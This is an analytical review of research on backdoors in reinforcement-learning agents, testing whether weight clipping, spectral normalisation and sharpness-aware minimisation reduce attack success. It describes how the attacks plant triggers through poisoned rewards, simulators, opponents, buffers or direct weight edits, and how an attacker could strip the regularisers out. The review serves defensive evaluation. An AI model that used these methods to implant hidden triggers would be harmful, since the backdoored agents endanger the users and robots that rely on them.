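# Weight clipping, spectral normalisation and sharpness-aware minimisation as defences against backdoors in reinforcement learning

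## Backdoors in reinforcement learning, and the training methods proposed against them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the agent take one chosen action (the target action) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in what it observes. Without the trigger, the agent performs normally, so a routine test of its performance does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers planted such backdoors in Atari-playing agents as early as 2019, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates one on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

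Researchers developed weight clipping, spectral normalisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to help networks generalise, train stably or keep learning for longer, but these methods might also make backdoors harder to plant. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation reduce attack success modestly and unevenly, while SAM can increase it.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the evidence. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger appearances at which the agent takes the target action. When an attacker inserted the backdoor into a finished agent, weight clipping lowered that rate by an average of 17.46% relative to no intervention, and spectral normalisation lowered it by 11.78%. On the two physics-simulation tasks, however, the rate was higher with weight clipping than without it (0.276 against 0.234), and across all tasks clipping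 reduced the backdoored agents' normal performance by about a fifth. SAM raised the rate on simulated robots from 0.178 to 0.326, but lowered it slightly on the simplest control tasks, from 0.736 to 0.684. All these methods had smaller effects when the attacker inserted the backdoor during the original training.

### States, actions, rewards and the networks in between

At each time step the environment produces a state, a description of the situation such as a screen image or a list of sensor readings. The agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for turning states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, so training adjusts the network's weights.

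Many algorithms train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. If Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s, then the advantage of that action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action has a positive advantage if it did better than the agent's average choice in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

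Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic algorithm of this kind. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates both networks on it, and then collects a new batch. Its objective is clipped to discourage any one update from moving the policy far from the version that gathered the data. This clipping applies to the training objective and is unrelated to weight clipping. PPO is common in robotics and game playing, and developers have used it to train large language models on human feedback. Ma and colleagues used it for their main experiments, with small networks of three or four layers and 64 units per hidden layer.

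### One agent with a backdoor

Lunar Lander is a standard simulated task in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently. The state consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and the agent has four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. One of the backdoored agents that Ma and colleagues trained scores 244 per episode without the trigger and −883 when the trigger forces the main engine on continuously. A policy that picks actions at random scores −175.

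A trigger can be a single false sensor reading. In one of the study's Lunar Lander backdoors, the tilt reading jumps to 3.14 radians, as if the lander were upside down, and the target action is to fire the main engine. To use the backdoor after deployment, an attacker has to be able to disturb that sensor.

A triggered agent can do far worse than random because it repeats the same wrong action at every step. It does not do worse than random in Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there. The triggered agent scores −1,379 and random actions score −1,410, so the backdoor only destroys the agent's skill. Even a few triggered steps can do serious harm, since a single bad action may leave the agent in a state from which it can earn little reward.

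*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "policy-level" backdoors, whose trigger switches the agent to a different course of behaviour (a car drives to the hospital instead of the school), from "action-level" backdoors, whose trigger produces one specific action, such as a sharp turn at a critical moment. Only action-level backdoors are relevant here, but an attacker who can repeat or withhold the trigger can still use them to change an agent's behaviour substantially.

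### How the rule gets in

An agent learns from transitions, which are records of a state, the action taken in it, and the reward that followed. An attacker plants a backdoor by corrupting a small share of these records so that the trigger appears in the state and the target action earns a high reward. The target action then has a large advantage in states that contain the trigger, so the actor learns to take it there. The agent continues to learn the real task in all other states.

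An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very little of an agent's experience. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted working backdoors in Atari agents by altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed dataset that someone can tamper with in advance, a reinforcement learning agent produces its data by interacting with an environment. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, also points out this difference. Because of it, the attacker has to reach the environment, the channel between environment and agent, or the place where the agent stores its experience.

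Four attacks recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in what the attacker controls:

- In TrojDRL, the attacker alters states and rewards as they pass between environment and agent, and in a stronger version the agent's actions too.
- In BadRL, by Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), the attacker has similar access plus a simulator of the task, and so can poison only the moments at which the target action would do most damage (0.003% of training steps).
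- In SleeperNets, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), the attacker alters only states and rewards, but does so after seeing each complete episode.
- In UNIDOOR, the attacker disturbs observations and edits stored transitions, and adjusts the size of the false reward during training according to how well the agent is doing.

UNIDOOR and *Angel or Demon* share a first author, Oubo Ma, so the main study tests its defences partly against an attack from the same group.

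The size of the false reward matters because the real task and the backdoor share one network. In the *UNIDOOR* experiments, a larger false reward tended to raise attack success and lower normal performance. With a fixed false reward, as in TrojDRL, results across 38 backdoor designs ranged from success to outright failure. Rathbun and colleagues constructed small decision problems in which a fixed false reward provably fails, either because the agent never comes to prefer the target action or because it learns the real task badly. So the backdoor and the real task conflict, at least in the cruder attacks, and a training method could favour either one.

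### Plasticity loss

The main study classes weight clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM as plasticity interventions, which are training methods intended to prevent plasticity loss. Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training continues. *AltNet* (2025) gives a practical test, under which a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised one. Plasticity loss differs from forgetting, where a network gets worse at old material.

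Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the agent did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By then most of the network's units had gone dormant, and the weights had grown steadily throughout. A penalty on large weights reduced the damage.

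Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the learning problem keeps changing. The data shift even in a fixed environment, since an agent that behaves differently visits different states. The targets shift too, because the critic has to predict the rewards of a policy that is still being trained, and the actor relies on the critic's changing estimates. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) stresses that each round of training also starts from the weights the last round produced, which suited an older problem.

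Researchers do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* derives two causes from theory, but Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causal mechanisms are still not clearly identified. Large weights, dormant units and a sharply curved loss tend to accompany plasticity loss, and most interventions target one of these symptoms.

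### Why these methods looked like candidate defences

Weight clipping limits every weight to a fixed range after each update. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* to improve generalisation and prevent both plasticity loss and the kind of collapse that PPO suffers in long runs.

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Researchers had used it to stabilise image-generating networks before *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that it strongly improved agents' performance.

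SAM looks for weights where the training loss is low and stays low under any small change to them. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues designed it to make image classifiers generalise better (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, 2020).

The argument for weight clipping, spectral normalisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as defences is that a network that learns a strong rule from a few hundredths of a percent of its experience should have unusual features that these methods suppress. The rule might depend on a few unusually large weights, which clipping would shrink. It might need a steep response, in which a small change to the input changes the action. Spectral normalisation would flatten that response by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change in its input). Or training might have settled in a sharp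 minimum, where the loss curves steeply around the current weights, and SAM steers training away from such minima.

Each step has some support. Elsayed and colleagues proved that clipping a standard network's weights puts an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Foret and colleagues found that SAM resists mislabelled training data about as well as methods built for that purpose, and poisoned data look at first like a special case of mislabelled data. Fine-Pruning, a backdoor defence described in *TrojanWorld* (2026), removes neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs, which makes sense only if a backdoor is partly separate from the rest of the network. Ma and colleagues found that a few weights in a backdoored agent had grown much larger than in a normally trained one. Sharpness also varied far more widely during training across their backdoored agents.

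This is still a hypothesis, and it has weaknesses that are apparent before any experiment. Large weights and a sharp loss may be side effects of a backdoor, so suppressing them might not remove it. A Lipschitz limit restricts the response *per unit* of input change, so even a fairly smooth network can change its action when the trigger is very large. One of the study's triggers for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, sets the cart's speed reading to 100, far beyond anything the cart reaches in normal play. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the method's benefit to agents mainly to better-behaved optimisation rather than to a smoother function. The analogy with bad labels is weak too, because random label errors contradict one another, whereas poisoned transitions are all consistent with the same rule.

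The most serious doubt comes from the theory behind SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues proved that an attacker can choose false rewards so that the optimal policy in training takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal on the real task when it doesn't, so an agent that learns this training problem well also learns the backdoor. Inserting a backdoor into an already trained agent likewise requires it to learn something new, which is the ability plasticity interventions are meant to protect. On this reasoning, a method that preserves plasticity as intended could just as easily help the attacker.

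## Who controls the training run

Weight clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM are regularisers that constrain a network while it learns. They can protect an agent only if the defender can get them included in the training run, which someone else often controls.

Clipping and SAM exist only in the training code. Clipping caps the weights after each update and SAM changes how each update is computed, so both stop working as soon as somebody continues the training without them. Spectral normalisation is part of the network, which divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value whenever the agent computes an action, so a copy of the agent includes the normalisation.

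Ma and colleagues ran their attacks under two threat models (assumptions about what the attacker can do). In from-scratch poisoning, the attacker inserts the backdoor while an honest trainer is first training the agent, so the trainer chooses which regularisers to use. In post-training injection, the attacker downloads a finished agent, trains it further to insert the backdoor, and republishes it, so the attacker makes that choice. The regularisers had larger effects in post-training injection, where the defender cannot require their use.

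### An honest trainer with poisoned data

An honest trainer can apply all three methods, and an attacker who controls only the data cannot remove them. They also reduce normal performance only slightly. Ma and colleagues measured benign task performance, the agent's score without the trigger, scaled so that 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the task's target score. Without an attack, it averaged 0.989 for ordinary training, 0.982 with weight clipping, 0.983 with spectral normalisation and 0.977 with sharpness-aware minimisation.

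The regularisers' benefit was also small. When the attacker poisoned the original training of simulated robots, the average attack success rate was 0.595 with no regulariser, 0.536 with weight clipping, 0.569 with spectral normalisation and 0.602 with sharpness-aware minimisation.

These experiments assume that the attacker can corrupt the agent's experience and nothing else. SleeperNets, one of the four attacks in the study, alters experience after the agent has collected it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this often requires malware with direct access to the memory of the trainer's machine. An attacker with that access could probably switch off weight clipping as well. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker with so much control would not need a backdoor.

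Both papers describe attacks that fit the assumption better. The attacker supplies something the trainer has chosen to train with, but the trainer still controls the learning algorithm and the optimiser (the routine that updates the weights).

### Poisoned simulators

Robot developers usually train in simulation, often with a simulator that someone else wrote. Rathbun and colleagues studied the case where the simulator's developer is the attacker. This attacker controls what the agent observes and whether the simulator carries out the agent's chosen action. The trainer computes the rewards separately, so the attacker cannot see or change them.

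With the trigger in 1% of training steps, backdoored PPO agents on three simulated-robot tasks took the target action at 92.4% to 98.5% of triggers. The simulator also interfered with up to another 2% of steps. On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the rate was 97.6% to 99.9%. Normal performance stayed close to that of clean agents. On Half Cheetah, a running task, for example, backdoored agents scored 1,628 and clean agents scored 1,736. The backdoors also carried over to two physical robots. One drove into another robot at a crossing, and the other, which was carrying a ball on a plate, spun round, crashed and dropped the ball.

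Rathbun and colleagues also proved a result similar to the one behind SleeperNets, for tasks in which acting at random is never the best policy. An agent that is optimal in the poisoned simulator takes the target action at every trigger and is also optimal on the real task. A regulariser could therefore block this backdoor only by keeping the agent from becoming optimal in the poisoned simulator.

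A trainer with a poisoned simulator could still use weight clipping, spectral normalisation or sharpness-aware minimisation. Some defences designed for backdoors would not work here because they need clean data for comparison, which this trainer does not have. Rathbun and colleagues did not test any of the three methods. They trained with the default settings of CleanRL, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning code, and concluded that no existing defence applies directly. For now, they advise using simulators whose code the trainer can inspect.

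### Poisoned training partners

Agents that interact with other agents, such as game players and self-driving cars, often practise against ready-made opponents. Liu and colleagues showed that a downloaded opponent can plant a backdoor in the trainee through its play alone. The attacker uses the opponent's moves to influence how easily the trainee wins. The trigger is a short sequence of moves by the opponent, such as standing still for four steps, and is meant to make the trainee perform a short sequence of harmful moves.

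*Fox in the Henhouse* tested all twelve combinations of three Atari games, two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, and attack success ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%. Only one combination reached the paper's headline rate of above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted. In that combination, which used the boxing game, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when triggers took up 30% of the steps.

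In the boxing game with PPO, the attack's success rate was 35.0% against a network that saw only the last ten frames and 91.3% against one with a longer memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with a better memory more easily connects the harmful moves with the easy wins that follow. The trainer chooses the network, so this is some evidence that the trainer's choices can greatly affect an attack's success, even when the attacker leaves the training code alone.

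Liu and colleagues did not test the three regularisers either. They tried only one defence, further training against clean opponents, which reduced the attack's success from 83.2% to 69.5% after 128,000 additional steps. Ma and colleagues studied neither the simulator attack nor the opponent attack.

Their results may not carry over to a poisoned simulator or opponent. All four attacks they tested rely on false rewards, and they attribute the sharp loss of backdoored agents partly to the size of those rewards. A poisoned simulator or opponent leaves the reward function unchanged, and the target action really does earn reward in the training environment. The oversized weights and sharp loss that these methods act on could be weaker or absent in such an agent. Finding out would require an experiment, but an easy one, since clipping takes only a few lines of code.

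### Training outsourced to an untrusted party

A customer who hands over the whole training job can ask for weight clipping but cannot make the contractor use it, or even make the contractor use reinforcement learning. BackdooRL, an earlier attack that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, assumes that the attacker has this much control. The attacker trains the victim's policy to imitate examples that the attacker generated. The attack reached 93.6% success in the boxing game. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defending finished agents, describes BackdooRL's trigger as a sequence of moves by an opponent, much like the trigger in the supply-chain attack.

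The customer needs only the finished network to check that every weight lies within the agreed range, or that a layer's largest singular value does not exceed the agreed limit, but a backdoored network can pass these checks. When Ma and colleagues applied clipping throughout post-training injection, attack success on the simplest control tasks was still 0.604, compared with 0.736 without clipping. SAM is harder to verify because it sets no fixed limit on the weights. The customer would have to measure sharpness, which requires a loss function and suitable data, and then decide how much is too much.

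### A finished agent, altered and republished

In post-training injection, the attacker runs the training that inserts the backdoor, though the original trainer may have been careful and honest. Ma and colleagues argue that the threat is realistic because people share agents on public platforms, fine-tune them and repackage them. Adding a backdoor to a working agent also usually takes less training than building a backdoored one from scratch.

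They concede in an appendix that the attacker need not keep the original trainer's regularisers. An attacker can drop weight clipping during further training with negligible effect on the agent's performance. Removing spectral normalisation, or the related layer normalisation, is "generally infeasible" in their view, because it tends to damage the agent badly or break it outright. This is plausible, since the agent learned with the normalisation in place and removing it suddenly changes the size of the signals passing through the network.

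The concession may still overstate how hard spectral normalisation is to remove. After training, the largest singular value is fixed, so dividing the weights by it once gives an ordinary network that behaves identically. (Layer normalisation is different because it rescales according to each input.) Ma and colleagues report no experiment in which an attacker removes a regulariser, so both halves of the concession are supported only by argument.

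They reply that an attacker may keep the regularisers anyway. The attacker wants the agent to keep performing well, since a drop would arouse suspicion, and may not know that a regulariser affects the backdoor. Such an attacker has a reason to keep whatever the original trainer used, or even to add other methods to make up for lost performance.

The study's measurements allow a rough test of this reply. The table gives benign task performance after post-training injection, averaged over the four attacks.

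| Method used during injection | Simplest control tasks | Physics-simulation tasks | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| Weight clipping | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.565 |
| SAM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |

An attacker who cares about normal performance would drop weight clipping, because it makes the agent worse on every group of tasks. The attacker could easily discover this, since the extra training already requires a working copy of the task. Spectral normalisation hardly lowers performance on the easier tasks but lowers it considerably on the robot tasks. SAM is the one method that such an attacker might add. Its improvement to normal performance on the robot tasks is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.23, but it also nearly doubled attack success there. So the reply works best for a careless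 attacker who reuses the original training script and never compares the results with and without clipping.

Ma and colleagues attribute clipping's stronger effect in this setting to the finished agents' large weights, which leave more to clip. If the original trainer had clipped the weights throughout, none would lie outside the range, so these agents seem to have trained without clipping until the backdoor was injected. If so, the performance losses in the table come partly from abruptly limiting the weights of a network that had learned without a limit. An attacker who merely kept existing clipping in place might lose much less performance.

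It would also mean that the study doesn't show whether clipping during the original training makes a backdoor harder to add later, after an attacker has turned the clipping off, which is the question that matters most to an honest provider.

### Tampered components and edited weights

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) divides agent development into stages, from finding code and ready-made models, through choosing software components, to training, packaging and deployment. Weight clipping and SAM act only during training, but Vyas and colleagues built one attack that enters before training and one that enters after it.

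In TrojanentRL, the attacker controls only the rollout buffer, the software component that stores the agent's recent experience until the next update, and an honest trainer runs everything else. Attack success on six Atari games ranged from 23% to 100%, roughly in line with TrojDRL, whose attacker needs much wider access. Vyas and colleagues argue that retraining the agent from scratch does not help if the trainer uses the same buffer again, because the new agent acquires the backdoor in the same way. They do not report a retraining experiment.

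If the buffer is corrupted, the trainer can still apply all three regularisers. The problem would then be much the same as in ordinary from-scratch poisoning, with false rewards attached to triggered states. A corrupted optimiser would be worse, because the code responsible for clipping could skip it while the trainer's settings still showed it as switched on. Compromised components are a practical concern. Vyas and colleagues cite the torchtriton incident, in which a malicious package replaced a genuine dependency of PyTorch, a popular deep learning library.

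InfrectroRL, their other attack, involves no training. The attacker directly changes some of a trained agent's weights, without needing the training data or environment. Across the same six games, the edited agents took the target action on 99.25% to 100% of triggers. Vyas and colleagues tried two existing defences for trained agents on three of those games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), and neither restored normal scores.

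This attack involves no training updates for weight clipping or SAM to act on, so the attacker does not have to remove them. Spectral normalisation could remain in the edited network and would rescale the altered weights, which might interfere with the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues did not test that, or either of the other two methods. Even if the normalisation did interfere, an attacker who republishes the agent can usually remove it by changing the network's code along with its weights.

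## The main experiment and its measures of success

To measure how plasticity interventions affect backdoors, Ma and colleagues ran training 9,024 times. They tested 47 backdoor designs with each of four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), two ways of planting the backdoor (from-scratch poisoning and post-training injection) and eight training settings. They ran each combination with three random seeds (47 × 4 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 9,024). The seed determines a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights, so comparing seeds shows how much a result depends on chance.

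The eight settings were no intervention, weight clipping, spectral normalisation, SAM, weight decay, layer normalisation, Shrink & Perturb and ReDo. Weight decay steadily pulls weights towards zero, layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer, Shrink & Perturb periodically shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise, and ReDo resets dormant units. Another 5,640 runs tested five combinations of interventions on the same backdoors.

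The nine tasks fall into three groups:

- The simplest control tasks are CartPole, Pendulum, Acrobot (swing a two-link chain above a line) and MountainCar (rock a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill). They account for 26 of the 47 backdoor designs.
- The physics-simulation tasks are Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, a two-legged walking machine. They account for 12 designs.
- The simulated robots are Hopper, which has one leg, Reacher, an arm, and Half Cheetah. They account for nine designs.

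Each trigger overwrites one number in the agent's state. The agent has one trigger to learn in 27 of the designs and two to four in the other 20.

Ma and colleagues capped poisoning at 0.4% of the agent's experience. They also modified the published attacks to make them comparable, so the results describe these modified versions. They let every attack alter recorded actions as well as states and rewards, which is more access than SleeperNets originally had. And they removed trigger optimisation from BadRL, the attack by Cui and colleagues, so that all four attacks used the same triggers.

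### Attack success rate and benign task performance

The study has two main measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggers at which the agent takes the target action) ÷ (all triggers shown).

If the trigger appears 200 times and the agent takes the target action 150 of those times, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.75. In some tasks the action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint, so an exact match is practically impossible. In these tasks, the attack counts as a success if the agent's action is within 0.05 of the target action (0.1 for Bipedal Walker).

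Benign task performance (BTP) rescales the agent's average score without the trigger:

BTP = (agent's score − random policy's score) ÷ (target score − random policy's score).

Ma and colleagues then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. In CartPole the agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, up to 500. A random policy scores about 18, and *UNIDOOR*, an earlier paper by Ma and colleagues, gives the official target as 475. An agent that averages 400 points therefore has a BTP of (400 − 18) ÷ (475 − 18) = 0.84. An agent that averages 498 would get 1.05, which is reduced to 1. That agent could lose 23 points per episode and still have a BTP of 1, so a BTP of 1.000 doesn't show that an intervention left the agent unharmed.

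The two measures match the attacker's two aims in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which are to make the attack succeed when a trigger appears and to keep the total reward unchanged when there is no trigger.

### Target actions without a backdoor

An agent with no backdoor sometimes takes the target action by chance. A CartPole agent can only push the cart left or right, so an agent that chose at random would have an ASR of 0.5. Its ASR would be about 0.33 in Acrobot and MountainCar, which have three actions, and 0.25 in Lunar Lander, which has four.

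A skilled clean agent may take the target action far more often than a random one. One of the CartPole triggers sets the pole's angle to −0.42 radians, so the pole leans well to the left. The target action is to push the cart left, which is also the right way to keep the pole from falling. Another trigger makes the pole appear to be falling left very fast, and its target action is also a push to the left. A clean agent would probably take the target action nearly every time either trigger appears, and these are two of only four CartPole triggers.

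The obvious control is to show the same triggers to clean agents and measure their ASR. The study's result tables omit this figure for the nine main tasks and give it only for two additional multi-agent games, Predator-Prey and WorldComm, where it was 0.000. Movement in those games is continuous, so chance matches are unlikely, and we can infer little about CartPole from this result.

A perfect defence would lower the ASR only to the clean agent's level. Suppose that level were 0.3 on the simplest control tasks, about what random choices would produce on average. In post-training injection, weight clipping lowers the ASR on these tasks from 0.736 to 0.604. This is a reduction of 18% in the whole ASR, but it would be a reduction of 30% in the part caused by the backdoor. The true clean-agent level could be higher or lower, and it might also change when the trainer adds a regulariser.

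On the robot tasks, ASR probably understates the attack's effect instead. The target action is usually full torque on every joint, and an attack succeeds only if the agent's action is within 0.05 of that target, measured across all joints together. If each of Half Cheetah's six joints is off by 0.03, the total distance is √6 × 0.03 = 0.073, and the attack counts as a failure even though the robot would move in almost the same way. An agent can therefore have an ASR near zero on a robot task even when the trigger affects it strongly.

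A trigger may harm an agent only by disturbing what the agent sees, rather than by activating a backdoor. *BAFFLE* (2022), which plants backdoors in fixed datasets that agents learn from, controls for this by testing triggers on clean agents too. Triggers reduced the performance of clean agents by 3.3% on average and that of poisoned agents by 27.4%, so most of the damage came from the backdoor. The same control would be useful in the main study, where some triggers are extreme, such as a cart speed of 100, which clean agents may also handle badly.

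### Measures from the defender's side

ASR and BTP were easy to interpret when researchers compared attacks, because an attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants a low ASR and a high BTP, so some summaries of the two numbers become misleading.

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues argue that neither measure has practical relevance on its own, and they combine the two in a harmonic mean:

CP = 2 × BTP × ASR ÷ (BTP + ASR).

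The combined score works well for ranking attacks because it is low whenever either the ASR or the BTP is low. But it can be misleading when a regulariser harms the agent's normal performance. A backdoored agent with an ASR of 0.8 and a BTP of 1 has a combined score of 0.89. If a regulariser halves the BTP and leaves the ASR unchanged, the score falls to 0.62. The attack looks much weaker, even though the trigger works as often as before and the user has a worse agent. The main study avoids this problem by reporting the two measures separately.

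Even considered on its own, a fall in BTP is ambiguous. It makes the backdoor less stealthy, but it also harms a user who deploys the agent without noticing the fall. It is therefore a drawback of the defence unless the trainer knows reliably how well the agent should perform.

Percentages need similar care when the starting value is low. SAM's 83% increase on the simulated robots in post-training injection started from 0.178, so it added only about 15 successes per 100 triggers. In the same setting, weight clipping's average reduction of 17.46% amounts to about eight fewer successes per 100.

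The ASR also gives every trigger equal weight, so a wrong engine burst just above the ground counts the same as one high in the air. A reduction from 0.4 to 0.3 therefore makes an agent safer only if an attacker cannot show the trigger more often, and the study does not measure this.

### Attack success with no intervention

The study measures every effect as a difference from the runs with no intervention. The table gives the averages for those runs over the four attacks.

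| Attack setting and measure | Simplest control tasks | Physics-simulation tasks | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch poisoning, ASR | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| From-scratch poisoning, BTP | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.867 |
| Post-training injection, ASR | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 |
| Post-training injection, BTP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 |

On the simplest tasks, injecting a backdoor after training succeeded about as often as injecting it during training, but on the other two groups of tasks it succeeded far less often.

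These averages combine attacks with very different success rates. In from-scratch poisoning of the robots, the ASR was 0.974 for TrojDRL, 0.888 for UNIDOOR, 0.493 for SleeperNets and 0.025 for BadRL. BadRL's ASR was even lower in post-training injection, at 0.005. A quarter of the robot runs therefore tested interventions against an attack that had failed without any defence. Those runs could show that an intervention helps the attacker, but they could hardly show that it protects the agent.

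BadRL may have failed because its trigger optimisation was removed. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of BadRL that tunes its triggers. With PPO, that version reached an ASR of 0.68 to 0.74 on the same three robots. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Larger effects after training

Ma and colleagues conclude that the interventions have small effects on from-scratch poisoning and larger ones on post-training injection, where six of the seven reduced the ASR on average and SAM increased it. In a summary for lay readers, they describe most of the interventions as providing "a slight shield".

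The contrast between the two settings holds for the three regularisers most relevant to this report. The changes in average ASR below weight the nine tasks equally.

| Method | From-scratch poisoning | Post-training injection |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | −0.031 | −0.077 |
| Spectral normalisation | −0.035 | −0.052 |
| SAM | −0.005 | +0.040 |

Weight decay, layer normalisation, Shrink & Perturb and ReDo don't fit the general claim that interventions have a larger effect after training. All four changed the average ASR by less in post-training injection than in from-scratch poisoning. Across all seven interventions, the average size of the change was almost the same, at 0.035 from scratch and 0.037 after training. As a percentage it was larger after training (8.5% against 5.5%), mainly because the attacks started from a lower ASR. The claim has better support for BTP, where the average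 change was 0.015 from scratch and 0.073 after training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network learns the two tasks. In from-scratch poisoning, it learns the real task and the backdoor together. Both are still changing, so further training soon rebuilds, in another form, whatever an intervention disrupts. A finished agent's weights are already fitted to the real task. Fitting the backdoor into those weights creates more conflict between the two tasks, and an intervention during this period adds to the conflict.

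They offer a similar explanation for BTP changing more than ASR. Normal behaviour depends on many weights working together, while the backdoor needs only a few, so restricting the weights does more lasting damage to normal behaviour. This counts against using these methods as defences, since the agent loses its skill before the attacker loses the backdoor. Part of the pattern may come from the measures, though, because in post-training injection BTP on six of the nine tasks started at its maximum of 1.000 and could only stay there or fall.

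In the *UNIDOOR* paper, Ma and colleagues gave a different reason why finished agents are harder to attack. When their attack planted a single backdoor, its ASR was 10.5% lower if it began after the agent had been trained than if it began from scratch. They attributed this to plasticity loss and suggested that attackers could do better by restoring the agent's plasticity.

The later experiment is a fair test of that suggestion, and the result mostly counts against it. If plasticity loss were the main obstacle, restoring plasticity should have helped the attacker. However, the average ASR fell slightly with both Shrink & Perturb and ReDo, which are meant to revive networks that have stopped learning, and only SAM raised it. Plasticity loss also does not explain why post-training injection worked so well on the simplest tasks, unless those agents had lost much less plasticity than the others.

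A third possibility is that a finished agent explores less. PPO agents usually try fewer unusual actions as training goes on, so an agent that has settled on a gait will rarely apply full torque to every joint and discover the false reward. The attackers in the study could alter recorded actions partly to get round this problem. Nobody has measured how well that works in a finished agent, or distinguished this explanation from the other two.

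### The control without an attack

A regulariser might reduce BTP by impairing learning, even without a backdoor. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained agents without poisoning under each of the seven interventions, and none changed average BTP by more than 0.012. They infer that the main experiment's falls in BTP came mainly from the interaction between the interventions and the attacks.

This control is reasonable for from-scratch poisoning, although the cap at 1 may hide some small losses. It isn't the right control for post-training injection, because the control agents had all of training to adapt to the intervention, whereas the injected agents seem to have faced it only once the attacker took over. The matching control would be to continue training a finished, clean agent with the intervention and without poisoned data. If BTP fell just as far, the attack would not be the cause.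 Without that comparison, the large losses that accompany weight clipping could come from either the attack or the clipping itself.

### Reliability of the results

The study is large, but much of its size comes from varying the backdoor and the attack on the same nine tasks. For any one intervention, attack and threat model, the robot average covers 27 runs on three robots, with three seeds for each of nine backdoor designs. An intervention that suits one of those robots can move the average.

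The reported spreads are often as large as the effects. On the robots in post-training injection, the ASR was 0.178 ± 0.157 with no intervention, 0.326 ± 0.131 with SAM and 0.096 ± 0.102 with weight clipping. The spreads include differences between tasks, so their size alone doesn't show that the effects are noise. With from-scratch poisoning on the two physics-simulation tasks, for example, BadRL had an ASR of 0.435 ± 0.424, as would happen if it nearly always worked on one task and nearly always failed on the other.

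The spread beside each overall average is the mean of the four attacks' spreads, so it can't serve as a margin of error. A better analysis would compare each run with the one that had the same backdoor, attack and seed but no intervention, and measure how consistently the ASR changed. The design allows this comparison, but the result tables give only means and spreads.

One of the study's side experiments gives a rough idea of how noisy the results are. Spectral normalisation estimates a layer's largest singular value by repeating a short calculation, and Ma and colleagues varied the number of repetitions from one to five. With TrojDRL on the physics-simulation tasks, the ASR varied between 0.165 and 0.233 with no clear trend, although the number of repetitions should matter little. The ASR with no intervention was 0.184. A difference of a few hundredths in a single attack and task group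 is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but averages over all attacks and tasks should be less noisy.

The results also depend on how the tasks are averaged. The study's overall percentages match an equal weighting of the nine tasks, under which SAM raised the ASR in post-training injection by about 9%. The increase would be about 3% if the three task groups were weighted by their number of backdoor designs, and about 14% if each group counted equally. The result for weight clipping varies less, with a reduction of between 15% and 18% under all three weightings.

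Several numbers in the paper also disagree with each other:

- For SleeperNets with from-scratch poisoning on the physics-simulation tasks, the baseline ASR is 0.620 in the table of single interventions and 0.460 in the table of combinations. The group average is then 0.608 or 0.568. Weight clipping's 0.587 is a small reduction from the first and a small increase from the second.
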